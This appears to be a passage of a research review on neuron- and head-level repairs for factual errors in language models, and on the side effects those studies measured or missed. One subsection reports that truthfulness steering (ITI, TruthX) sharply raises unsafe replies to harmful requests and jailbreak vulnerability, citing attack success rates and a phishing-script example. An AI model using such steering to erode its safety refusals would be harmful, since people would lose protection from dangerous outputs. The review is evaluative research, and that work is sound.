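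Average probability is the wrong measure of whether GPT-2 small is better off without its last MLP. Removing the MLP raises the average probability of the correct token, but it also raises perplexity. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), a companion paper, reports an increase from 32.3 to 37.7, or 16.9%, on the same kind of text. Perplexity rises by 10.1% even where all seven consensus neurons are active and the MLP lowers the correct token's probability most.

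Removing a model's last MLP can raise the average probability it gives the right word while also raising perplexity. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another, and removing its last MLP changes these to 0.7 and 0.05. The average probability rises from 0.30 to 0.375. But perplexity depends on the product of the probabilities, which falls from 0.05 to 0.035, so perplexity rises from 4.5 to 5.3.

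Skipping the MLP also makes the model's first choices less accurate. Where all seven consensus neurons are active, the MLP makes the right token the first choice in 7,674 places and displaces it in 3,530. This is a net gain of about 5% of the 77,950 tokens in this group, although the MLP lowers the right token's average probability by two percentage points. Balogh calls the MLP's contribution to these tokens noise and suggests skipping it, but his own perplexity figures contradict this.

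This evidence directly supports Lv and colleagues' explanation, but it is also a problem for their repair. Their rise from 5.53% to 25.93% and Balogh's 8 points are both changes in average probability, and removing a useful MLP looks like an improvement by that measure. One limitation is that Balogh's consensus pattern does not appear in GPT-2 medium or large.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

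Some neurons in the last layer do little except lower the model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies these *entropy neurons*, so called because they spread the output probabilities more evenly. They have large output weights, but they write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing, so they hardly favour any word. They work through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its own spread. An entropy neuron makes the stream larger, so the division shrinks everything else in it and moves all the logits closer together. For example, if two words have logits of 6 and 2, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second. Halving both logits reduces this to about 7 times, but the first word is still the more likely one.

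Stolfo and colleagues found these entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2. In GPT-2 small, they capped one of the strongest, neuron 2378 of layer 11, at its average activation. The loss fell slightly where the model was already right and rose sharply where it was confidently wrong, as expected if the neuron curbs overconfidence. At least four of their entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, including this one, are also among Balogh's 20 exception neurons, so the 2% rise in perplexity comes partly from losing this safeguard against overconfidence. Subtracting Lv and colleagues' constant probably weakens the safeguard too, because the constant includes whatever these neurons add on every prompt.

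Lowering confidence does not always mean promoting common words like "the", which complicates the "average word" idea. Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. One of them, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, lowers confidence by suppressing common words and promoting rare ones, because the model otherwise predicts common words too often.

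Later experiments support this account of what these neurons do. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that replacing any one of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium with its average activation raised the loss on ordinary text. They also trained versions of GPT-2 without the normalisation that these neurons rely on. In GPT-2 medium, this increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 0.019 to 0.034. Most of the new models did almost as well as the originals, but the largest had an average loss of 130 on one collection of text, against 2.4 for the original. The median barely changed (1.09 against 1.01), so a few passages with extremely confident errors caused almost all of the increase. Removing normalisation everywhere is much more drastic than a repair, but the result shows that a test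 on typical prompts can miss the worst damage from overconfidence.

Removing these neurons can also damage factual recall. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that removing the entropy neurons shifts some answers from the memorized fact to the prompt's claim when the two conflict. The shift was small, ranging from 2% in Pythia-1.4B to 6.2% in Llama 3 8B, but larger than when random sets of neurons were removed from the same model. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that removing 30 entropy neurons consistently made models more confident in their answers on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, while removing 50 random neurons had almost no effect. A repair meant to bring out memorized facts could therefore make a model more likely to repeat false statements from the prompt, and more confident in them.

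Chat models are more confident than base models even before the repair. The chat version of Llama 2 7B gives the right capital a probability of 76.6%, compared with 29.1% for the base model. Lv and colleagues guess that training on human preferences weakens the last layer's suppression. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, in models before and after such training, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. Whatever the cause, a chat model has less to gain from this repair on questions about capitals.

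### Answers that are correct but already given

Late layers also suppress correct answers to prevent repetition. If the prompt asks for three cities in China and the model has already written "Beijing", repeating it would be accurate but no longer a good answer. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied such questions in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using cities of a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor. They kept only the cases in which the model gave three correct answers, which for Llama left 122 of 168 countries.

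At every step, the MLPs in the middle and later layers promote all three answers, including those the model has already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits, and the MLPs strengthen this effect. When Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers, the MLPs suppressed those answers less and also promoted the new ones less, so the model uses its earlier answers both to avoid repetition and to find the next item.

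Unlike the mechanism Lv and colleagues describe, this one starts several layers earlier and depends on what the prompt already contains. In the last layers, the logits of the answers rise again, most of all for answers not yet given. Yan and Jia suggest that this rise may be an adjustment of confidence. Their evidence comes from reading out intermediate results and blocking attention, with one phrasing per model and dataset, and they did not test a repair.

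Still, the stricter masks would stop the last layer's heads from attending to any earlier answer. Earlier layers would still suppress some repetition, so the model might repeat itself only occasionally, for example by listing Beijing, Shanghai and Beijing. Lv and colleagues could not detect this with their prompts, because each requires a single answer that has not yet appeared.

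## Scaling truthfulness heads and hallucination neurons

The repairs described so far each address one kind of failure, such as a falsehood in the prompt or a last layer that suppresses the right answer. Two other interventions aim to reduce false answers in general. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the activations of a few dozen attention heads in a direction associated with true answers. The second intervention weakens *H-neurons*, MLP neurons that tend to be active when a model hallucinates. Both act on every prompt, so they could also change correct answers, ordinary text, and how readily the model uses information from the user.

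### How ITI picks its heads and directions

Li and colleagues developed ITI on LLaMA-7B, a model that is now long out of date. Their benchmark of common misconceptions, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which makes 5,918 question-answer pairs. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a classifier that sees only this head's activation $z$ at the end of the answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be true:

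$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot z}}$$

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) trains a probe on each attention head's activations, using four fifths of the question-answer pairs for training and the rest for testing. Many probes scored about 50%, which is chance, while the best one (layer 14, head 18) reached 83.3%. ITI shifts the activations of only the 48 heads whose probes scored highest.

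Li and colleagues shifted each head along the difference between its average activation on true answers and its average on false ones, which worked better than shifting it along $\theta$. They set the strength $\beta$ to 15, so each chosen head moves 15 standard deviations in this direction at every word the model writes. Activations rarely lie more than three or four standard deviations from their average, so this takes the heads far outside their normal range.

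They chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 using 81 of the questions, weighing truthfulness against how much the model's predictions on web text changed. Measuring the change on web text gave them a reason to avoid harsh settings, which a search over known errors alone would not have done.

### Truthful answers, empty answers and ordinary text

Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 grade the answers, one for truth and one for informativeness, and the benchmark's main score is the product of the two scores. In the table, the informative share is the main score divided by the truth score. Perplexity on web text is $e$ raised to the average loss, so LLaMA's rise in loss from 2.16 to 2.48 multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.32}$, or about 1.38. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

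| Model | True (%) | True × informative (%) | Informative (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 97 | |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 89 | +38% |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99 | |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6 | 65.1 | 98 | +43% |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 93 | |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6 | 74.0 | 84 | +108% |

The gains are large, especially for Alpaca. Some of the gains in LLaMA and Vicuna come from not answering, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true. The share of uninformative answers rose by about 8 points in LLaMA and 9 in Vicuna, so these answers may account for up to 8 points of LLaMA's 18-point gain in truthfulness and up to 9 of Vicuna's 33. At higher strengths, "no comment" answers became more common and the main score fell again.

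LLaMA's accuracy on the multiple-choice version also barely improved, from 25.7% to 25.9%, while the other two models gained 4 to 6 points. If ITI simply helped a model reach facts it already stored, we would expect its multiple-choice and free-writing scores to rise together. ITI may mostly change how a model answers when it writes freely, for example by making it more cautious.

ITI's damage to performance on ordinary text looks high next to other interventions in this field, though Li and colleagues call it relatively low. When Balogh removed GPT-2 small's entire last MLP, perplexity rose by 17%. ITI raised LLaMA's perplexity by more than twice as much and more than doubled Vicuna's. The models differ, so the comparison is loose.

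Most of this damage seems to depend on the direction chosen. A shift of 20 standard deviations in a random direction raised perplexity by only 3% and barely affected truthfulness, while a shift of the same strength in the chosen direction raised perplexity by 28%. However, activations may vary less along a random direction, which would make the random shift smaller in absolute terms.

In another variant, Li and colleagues picked the same number of individual activation values from across the model instead of whole heads. This gave 55.3% true answers, the highest share of any LLaMA variant they tested this way, but perplexity on web text rose to more than six times its normal level, so a fluency score is also necessary.

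Putting example questions with true answers in the prompt was much simpler than ITI alone and worked better, bringing LLaMA to 49.5% on the main score. Adding ITI to the examples gained another 1.9 points. The examples don't change the model's components, and anyone can remove them from the prompt.

### Checks on other benchmarks and newer models

Li and colleagues also tested ITI on three other benchmarks without changing the heads or strength. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real queries to Google), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. This is better evidence than most repair studies offer, because these questions were not used to choose the heads.

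Like CounterFact's neighbourhood score, the first two tests are weak because they compare the probabilities of only two answers. For each question, GPT-4 wrote one plausible false answer, and the model passed if it gave the true answer a higher probability. A model that now prefers to say "I have no comment" could still pass. Li and colleagues suspect that the gain on MMLU is larger because its format resembles TruthfulQA's.

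Results vary a lot across newer models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applied ITI to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. At a strength of 20, Llama repeated a single token over and over, and a classifier that searches for set phrases may mistake this output for a refusal. Gemma did not collapse, and its MMLU accuracy remained stable. Llama also repeated the question at a strength of 0, which should change nothing. The software that intercepts the activations is therefore probably part of the problem, and the collapse at 20 can't be confidently attributed to ITI itself.

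Related methods, called *steering*, also add a vector to a model's activations during a run. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty with one method, StTP, lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. StTP corrects any token whose activation lies on the wrong side of an "honesty" boundary. In this model, the activations of many neutral tokens also lie on that side, so StTP steered answers that needed no correction. With another method, StMP, the score stayed within about 3 points of the original.

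The loss thus depends on the model, the method and the steering strength, so a single figure for "steering" means little. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) gives a more informative comparison for two Gemma 2 models by plotting the loss on MMLU and on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, against how strongly the steered model expresses the intended concept. This helps show when an intervention does little damage only because it barely works.

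### Weaker refusals of harmful requests

Benchmarks of knowledge and language do not test whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* after applying ITI and TruthX, a similar method that learns its "truthful" direction with a separate small network. They gave the models harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject collections and used another model to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe replies is the *attack success rate*.

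In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, both methods raised TruthfulQA scores and the attack success rate. With ITI, the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models gave unsafe replies to 26%, 9% and 21% of AdvBench requests, and to 14%, 24% and 8% of StrongReject requests. These rates show no clear trend with model size. Mahmoud and colleagues do not list the rates for these three models without ITI.

In a further experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues varied the steering strength. They trained a small add-on to make Llama 3 8B answer TruthfulQA questions wrongly by writing a single direction into its residual stream. Steering the model the opposite way should make it more truthful. All figures are percentages.

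| Strength towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to a strength of 2, the model still refuses harmful requests but is hardly more truthful. Nearly all of the gain in truthfulness comes at strengths where refusals break down. Someone who tuned the strength on TruthfulQA alone would choose 5, where the model gives unsafe replies to about three quarters of AdvBench requests.

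Some of these replies are less alarming than the rates suggest. In one successful attack that Mahmoud and colleagues print for ITI, the prompt is a request for a tutorial on starting a fire that spreads "quickly and safely", and the model gives instructions for a campfire. Another reply is a phishing script, which is clearly harmful. In a third, the model answers a question about race and crime that it had refused before. Whether that counts as a loss depends on one's view of the original refusal.

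ITI can make LLaMA-7B say "I have no comment" more often and also make a chat model refuse less because these are different behaviours. TruthfulQA accepts declining to comment when a question has no known answer. It otherwise rewards plain factual replies, including on sensitive topics, so a direction learned from it may well reduce refusals that have nothing to do with uncertainty.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that the same heads support both false answers and refusals. They removed heads one at a time and classified a head as a hallucination head if its removal lowered the log-probability of a wrong answer more than that of a right answer. They found refusal heads in the same way, using pairs of refusals and harmful replies, and many heads belonged to both groups. When they disabled the top 20 shared heads and strengthened heads that do not support refusals,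 the attack success rate rose sharply.

This is weak support for the explanation, because disabling heads that support refusals should weaken refusals whether or not those heads also support false answers. The baseline was also the unmodified model, not one with 20 other heads disabled.

Steering unrelated to truthfulness can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered chat models towards complying with harmless requests and, separately, towards writing in JSON. Both lowered the refusal rate, JSON by less. Steering towards compliance cut the refusals of Llama 2 7B Chat from 90% to 83%. The tendency to refuse may be easy to disturb, in which case a truthfulness repair would weaken it even if truthfulness and refusal shared no heads.

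Testing only direct requests, such as those in AdvBench, may also understate the damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), models steered to refuse fewer harmless requests still mostly refused plainly harmful ones, but they became consistently more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

### Finding neurons that go with false answers

H-neurons are much smaller targets. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for them in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model TriviaQA questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. GPT-4o then marked the words in each reply that gave the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not add noise.

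For each neuron $u$, they computed the length of what it adds to the residual stream as a share of the length of the whole MLP output:

$$\text{CETT}_u = \frac{\lVert n_u w_u \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$$

The CETT measure ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes towards the right answer can have the same value as one that pushes away from it.

Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on these values to distinguish the answer words of wrong replies from the answer words of right replies and all filler words. A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights, $\lambda \sum_u |\theta_u|$, set most of them to exactly zero, and the neurons that kept a positive weight are the H-neurons. There are only about 160 in Mistral 7B, 35 in Gemma 3 4B and nine or so in Llama 3.1 8B. On new TriviaQA questions, the classifiers told right from wrong answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68%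 for equal numbers of random neurons.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, determines how many neurons qualify. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of two scores:

$$\text{detection accuracy} + \text{TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons at } \alpha = 0$$

The second score favours neurons that can be suppressed without harming trivia recall. This is a sensible precaution, and few other repair studies check for damage during selection. But a good TriviaQA result after suppression partly reflects this selection, so it is not independent evidence of specificity. The check also covers only one kind of ability.

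### Four tests in which complying is wrong

Gao and colleagues suspected that H-neurons reflect *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when it is false or harmful. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured responses to questions with false premises (about "cat feathers", for instance), passages with false information, challenges such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and harmful requests that used a jailbreak.

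Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. Gao and colleagues give an average slope of 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, as their plots suggest, switching the neurons off would lower compliance by only 2 or 3 points on average. The response was also uneven, with some models complying less at intermediate values and Gemma 3 4B becoming less sycophantic when the neurons were strongly amplified.

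In all four tests, the compliant reply is wrong. Gao and colleagues did not run the counterparts to these tests, in which complying is right.

| Test | Counted as a failure | What a useful model must still do |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | answering as if the premise were true | answer when a surprising premise is true |
| False passages | adopting the passage's claim | adopt a correct claim that it did not know |
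| Challenges | dropping a right answer | drop a wrong answer |
| Jailbreaks | giving a harmful reply | help with harmless requests that sound dangerous |

A model that never agreed with anyone would score very well on the left side of this table but would be useless. Even a model that wrote nonsense would get a perfect score on the false passages and the jailbreaks, since nonsense neither matches the passage's answer nor helps with a harmful request. The results suggest that the neurons influence compliance, but they don't show whether the model judges better or just complies less with everything.

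Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons "proves insufficient for effective control", because reducing hallucinations has to be balanced against helpfulness. But they report no measurements of helpfulness, fluency or other abilities.

### Use of correct context

The test with false passages is the most relevant to whether suppression makes a model worse at using correct ones. It uses part of FaithEval, a benchmark that gives the model a passage containing invented information and asks it to answer from that passage. Gao and colleagues count giving the passage's answer as over-compliance, even though the prompt asks for it, so the improvement they report under suppression is also a loss in the ability to answer from a supplied text.

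The loss probably extends to true passages, because a neuron's fixed scaling factor is the same whether or not a passage is accurate. The model can at most detect that a passage disagrees with its memory, which happens with new information as well as false information. Suppression should matter less when the passage agrees with the model's memory, since either source leads to the same answer.

Results from steering in the opposite direction fit this. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* also steered models to follow passages that update what they had learned. Their accuracy held up without a passage but fell significantly when the prompt contained distracting information. Since steering models towards their prompts made them rely on text they should have ignored, steering them away could well make them miss information they need.

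One could measure this for H-neurons by giving a model passages about events after its training and counting how many questions about them it answers correctly with the neurons on and off. The loss might be small, since the average effect in Gao and colleagues' tests was 2 or 3 points. But it would affect the questions for which people most need to supply a document.

### Three tests of factual accuracy

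Gao and colleagues did not show that suppression makes models more accurate. Three studies from 2026 tested this or something close to it.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They found 9 neurons in Gemma on TriviaQA and 7 in MedGemma on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They set these neurons to zero or doubled them on 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds. As a control, they did the same to random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

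| Model and questions | Unmodified | H-neurons at 0 | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing the supposed hallucination neurons (H-neurons) made both models slightly less accurate. Gemma's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, but suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, and the one-point difference is only five questions in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing H-neurons lowered it.

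Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effect is real and exceeds that of the random control. But their significance test (p < 0.001 for Gemma, 0.026 for MedGemma) compares suppression with the unmodified model, not with the random control. Changes of one or two points seem to occur whichever neurons one removes. Cavus and colleagues note that they did not test general abilities with benchmarks such as MMLU, so suppression may have weakened the models more broadly.

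Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that scaling H-neurons had almost no effect. They searched for H-neurons separately in six areas, including trivia, law, finance and computer code. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 on 200 new questions per area. Setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven more wrong answers over 3,600 questions. Tripling them lowered the rate by 0.0006, and scaling the random neurons had no measurable effect.

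Scaling one area's neurons on another area's questions did no harm either (+0.0001), although the neurons are quite specific to an area. Vaddi and Vaddi measured detection of wrong answers with the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over five models, it was 0.783 within an area and 0.563 when they applied a classifier to another area. In one extreme case it was 0.210, meaning that neurons associated with errors about code were associated with correct answers about morality. Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing neurons from the wrong area could increase errors. It did not in their test, probably because the scaling was too weak to change many answers in either direction.

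Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer, with an AUROC of 0.868 from TriviaQA to BioASQ. However, their data sets all consist of factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi included tasks such as judging the mood of financial news. A repair based on trivia neurons may therefore act on the right signal for other factual questions but on an unrelated one for other tasks.

The third study, *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of medical questions. Its classifiers detected wrong answers well (AUROC 0.77 to 0.86), but so did classifiers that used 500 random neurons from the same layer.

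They then steered the most informative layer of each model on held-out questions. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, against 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger steering did not make the answers more accurate. The selected neurons showed no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and data set.

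A small advantage is still possible, since the interval only just includes zero. Some of the tests had little chance of detecting one. On one data set, Llama gave only 89 wrong answers in almost 5,000, which leaves about 18 in the held-out fifth. The result is more convincing for the two sets of exam questions, where wrong answers are common.

### How the results fit together

These studies contradict the original less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, while the others measured factual accuracy, and a neuron can affect how readily a model goes along with a user without affecting how accurately it recalls facts. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this explanation themselves.

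Gao and colleagues favoured sets of neurons whose suppression leaves TriviaQA performance intact. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty, and Vaddi and Vaddi tuned it for detection only. Neither follow-up selected neurons to preserve trivia performance, which might explain why suppression reduced Gemma's accuracy somewhat.

The interventions also differed in size and kind. For Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues suppressed 9 neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues had about 35. Vankadaru and colleagues worked on a single layer and ranked neurons by how well each separates right from wrong answers. A small intervention in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons may have no effect regardless of its target, particularly if other neurons carry the same signal.

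In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined were closely correlated (above 0.7) with neurons that the search had left out. When they repeated the search on resampled data, the selections overlapped only moderately. The classifier's penalty tends to select one neuron from a group of similar ones more or less arbitrarily, so suppressing the selected neurons seems to leave the others in place.

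It is also possible that the neurons respond to the model's uncertainty without causing the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues found them using questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. In most of these cases the model probably doesn't have the fact, so scaling neurons could not bring out the right answer. At best, a repair could make the model say that it doesn't know.

A plain accuracy score would not show such an improvement. Cavus and colleagues counted any reply with an explicit refusal as incorrect when they selected their neurons, and they apparently used the same judge to score the suppressed models. If so, changing a wrong answer to "I don't know" leaves the score unchanged, while changing a right answer lowers it. Gemma could therefore have lost 2.4 points because it became more cautious. TruthfulQA counts such replies as true, so the same change in behaviour would lower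 the accuracy score but raise the TruthfulQA score.

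## Which side effects repair studies measured

Counting right answers that became wrong separately from those that became refusals would have settled most of the question about Gemma. The studies that first proposed the repairs often have larger gaps in what they measured.

The sample includes twelve of these studies. A study qualifies if it changes what chosen components contribute, to correct wrong factual answers or make false ones rarer, and reports how well that worked. This rule excludes follow-up tests of other people's repairs (such as Campregher and colleagues'), editors like ROME, and methods that change only the prompt. Eight of the studies are already familiar, from knowledge neurons to H-neurons. The other four differ enough to need explanation.

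### Four further repairs

A factual error can arise at two stages. Either the early MLP layers supply too little information about the subject, or they supply enough and the later attention heads pick the wrong attribute. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted errors by projecting the MLP outputs at the subject onto the vocabulary. If the right answer never reached the top 1% of words in any layer, they attributed the error to the MLPs, and otherwise to the heads. By this test, 78% of errors in the chat version of Llama 2 7B came from the heads, while 67% of GPT-J's came from the MLPs.

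Their repair adds a term to the usual fine-tuning loss. For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, to which the model gave the wrong answer $y'$, the term is

$$-\sum_{l} \log p_m^{l}(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{l} \log \frac{p_a^{l}(y \mid x)}{p_a^{l}(y' \mid x)}$$

where $p_m^l$ is the probability a word would have if the prediction came from layer $l$'s MLP output alone, and $p_a^l$ is the same for the attention output. Both sums run over layers 20 to 25. The first pushes the MLPs towards the right answer, and the second pushes attention to prefer it to the wrong one. This is the least localised repair in the sample, since nothing in the description confines the weight changes to those layers.

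Yu, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on questions they had got wrong, and then tested them on the questions they had originally got right. Between 89.4% and 95.8% of those answers stayed right, which is a break rate of 4% to 11%. On Natural Questions, plain fine-tuning broke 17.7% of Llama 2's right answers and the new loss only 4.5%. (On TruthfulQA, plain fine-tuning did slightly less damage in two of the three models.)

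The fix rate, 44% to 50%, is less informative because it comes from paraphrases of the training questions, whose answers the model had just learned. On new questions, the model would presumably still get some wrong that it used to get right, and how many errors it would fix is unknown.

One of their printed examples has a wrong label. The dataset used for the diagnosis lists Germany as Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace, so the model's answer, Russia, counts as an error, although Nabokov was born in St Petersburg. A repair trained on such a record would replace a correct answer with a wrong one and still count as a fix.

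**Rewriting an attention matrix.** The second repair, CREME, targets two-hop questions. For example, Llama 2 7B answers "France" when asked for the country of C. Auguste Dupin's creator. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) run the model on this question and on the direct one about Poe. They then alter the attention output matrices of a few middle layers so that the two-hop question produces the attention output of the direct one.

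Let $W$ be such a matrix, $k_*$ its input on the two-hop question and $v_*$ its output on the direct question. For any input $k$, the edited matrix gives

$$\hat W k = W k + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

where $C$ summarises typical inputs, sampled from Wikipedia. For $k = k_*$ the fraction is 1 and the output is exactly $v_*$. Every other input receives the same correction multiplied by its own fraction, which is small if the input has little in common with $k_*$. The method never needs the final answer, so it fits the idea that the model already has the facts.

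The repairs also improved answers to related questions. After one edit on Dupin's country, the model correctly gave Baltimore instead of Paris as the place where his creator died. Across the dataset, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 18.3% on paraphrases and from 29.9% to 38.3% on questions that share only the first fact.

Li, Jiang and colleagues measured CREME's specificity by checking whether each edit made the edited answer more likely on about nine irrelevant two-hop questions. The answer's probability rose by an average of 86% in Llama 2, from a baseline of 0.3%, and by 124% in a 3-billion-parameter model, from 0.6%. ROME raised it by 537% in the smaller model, so CREME affected irrelevant questions relatively little.

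This score does not measure whether the irrelevant questions kept their own answers. One of them asks which continent Emma Bunton's country is in. If the edited model replied "the", CREME would still score well, because "the" is not the edited answer. The dataset lists the right answer to each irrelevant question ("Europe" here), so computing a break rate would have required no new data.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) also studies two-hop questions and suggests that models sometimes find the intermediate answer only after the layers that could use it. Its *back-patching* experiment copies the residual stream at one position from a later layer to an earlier one, then reruns the rest of the model. This corrected 32% to 66% of wrong answers in six models, and all the originally right answers stayed right.

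That 100% is nearly meaningless as a check for damage, because an answer counts as right if *any* pair of source and target layers produces it. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, which gives 496 possible pairs. Even if each pair broke a random half of the right answers, almost every question would still be answered correctly with at least one pair.

Luck could also inflate the fix rate. If each of the 496 pairs had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, about 39% of the errors would appear to be fixed, close to the 41% to 42% reported for this model. This comparison is rough, because the pairs are not independent and the successes cluster in particular layers, which pure luck would not produce. But the reported figure uses the best pair for each question, chosen with knowledge of the answer, and no single repair applied to every question would do as well.

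*LANCET* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how truthfulness repairs affect a model's grasp of how one statement in a text relates to the next, using the PDTB benchmark. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, TruthX cut the score from 17.4 to 5.8, and inference-time intervention cut it to 14.8. In a DeepSeek model of the same size, inference-time intervention raised the score slightly, from 15.1 to 15.7.

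The score appears to be the product of three percentages, since multiplying them reproduces the published totals. TruthX's score dropped sharply because one of them, robustness to counterfactual questions, fell from 27.1% to 9.6%, while the other two barely changed.

Lancet first looks for neurons that affect the loss more on false answers than on true ones, and discards those that matter for PDTB. It then links neurons whose activations correlate differently on false and true answers, and multiplies the weights of each neuron $u$ by $1 - s_u$, where

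$$s_u = s_0 \cdot \max_v \text{HDR}_{vu} \cdot e^{-\lambda d_u}$$

$\text{HDR}_{vu}$ measures how much the correlation between neurons $v$ and $u$ changes on false answers, $d_u$ is the distance from the nearest source neuron, and $s_0$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The source neurons get $s_u = 1$, which removes them, and the neurons most important for true answers get $s_u = 0$. Llama 2's main TruthfulQA score rose from 57.6 to 67.8 and its PDTB score from 17.4 to 27.6.

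The PDTB result is not independent evidence, because Wang, Li and colleagues also used PDTB to choose the neurons, much as Gao and colleagues used TriviaQA. It is also surprisingly good for a method that suppresses neurons, since it beat fine-tuning the model on PDTB itself, which reached only 23.7.

### What the twelve studies checked

In the table, "yes" means the study reports a figure for the effect of its own intervention. Researchers may have run a check marked "not found" without reporting it. General benchmarks test abilities other than factual recall, though a broad exam such as MMLU counts. A "yes" in the column for previously correct answers requires a break rate or its equivalent, not just a change in overall accuracy.

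| Study | Same-relation facts | Unrelated facts | Perplexity or KL on ordinary text | General benchmarks | Previously correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | yes | yes | not found | not found | not found |
| Yu, Merullo and Pavlick | not found | transfer only | not found (claim without a figure) | not found | not found |
| Ortu and colleagues | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
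| Jin and colleagues | not found | transfer only | not found | not found | not found |
| Li, Patel and colleagues (inference-time intervention) | not found | yes | yes | yes | net accuracy only |
| Lv and colleagues | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Wang and colleagues (two-hop neurons) | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Gao and colleagues | not found | selection only | not found | not found | not found |
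| Yu, Cao and colleagues | not found | yes | not found | not found | yes |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues (CREME) | not found | yes | not found | not found | net accuracy only |
| *Hopping Too Late* (back-patching) | not found | not found | not found | not found | yes, best layer pair only |
| Wang, Li and colleagues (Lancet) | not found | not found | not found | yes, also used for selection | not found |

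"Transfer only" marks studies that tried the repair on other relations to see whether it fixed the same kind of error there. This test shows how widely the repair works but reveals little about its effect on questions that needed no repair. Dai and colleagues measured perplexity, but on other facts, so their measurement counts in the first two columns.

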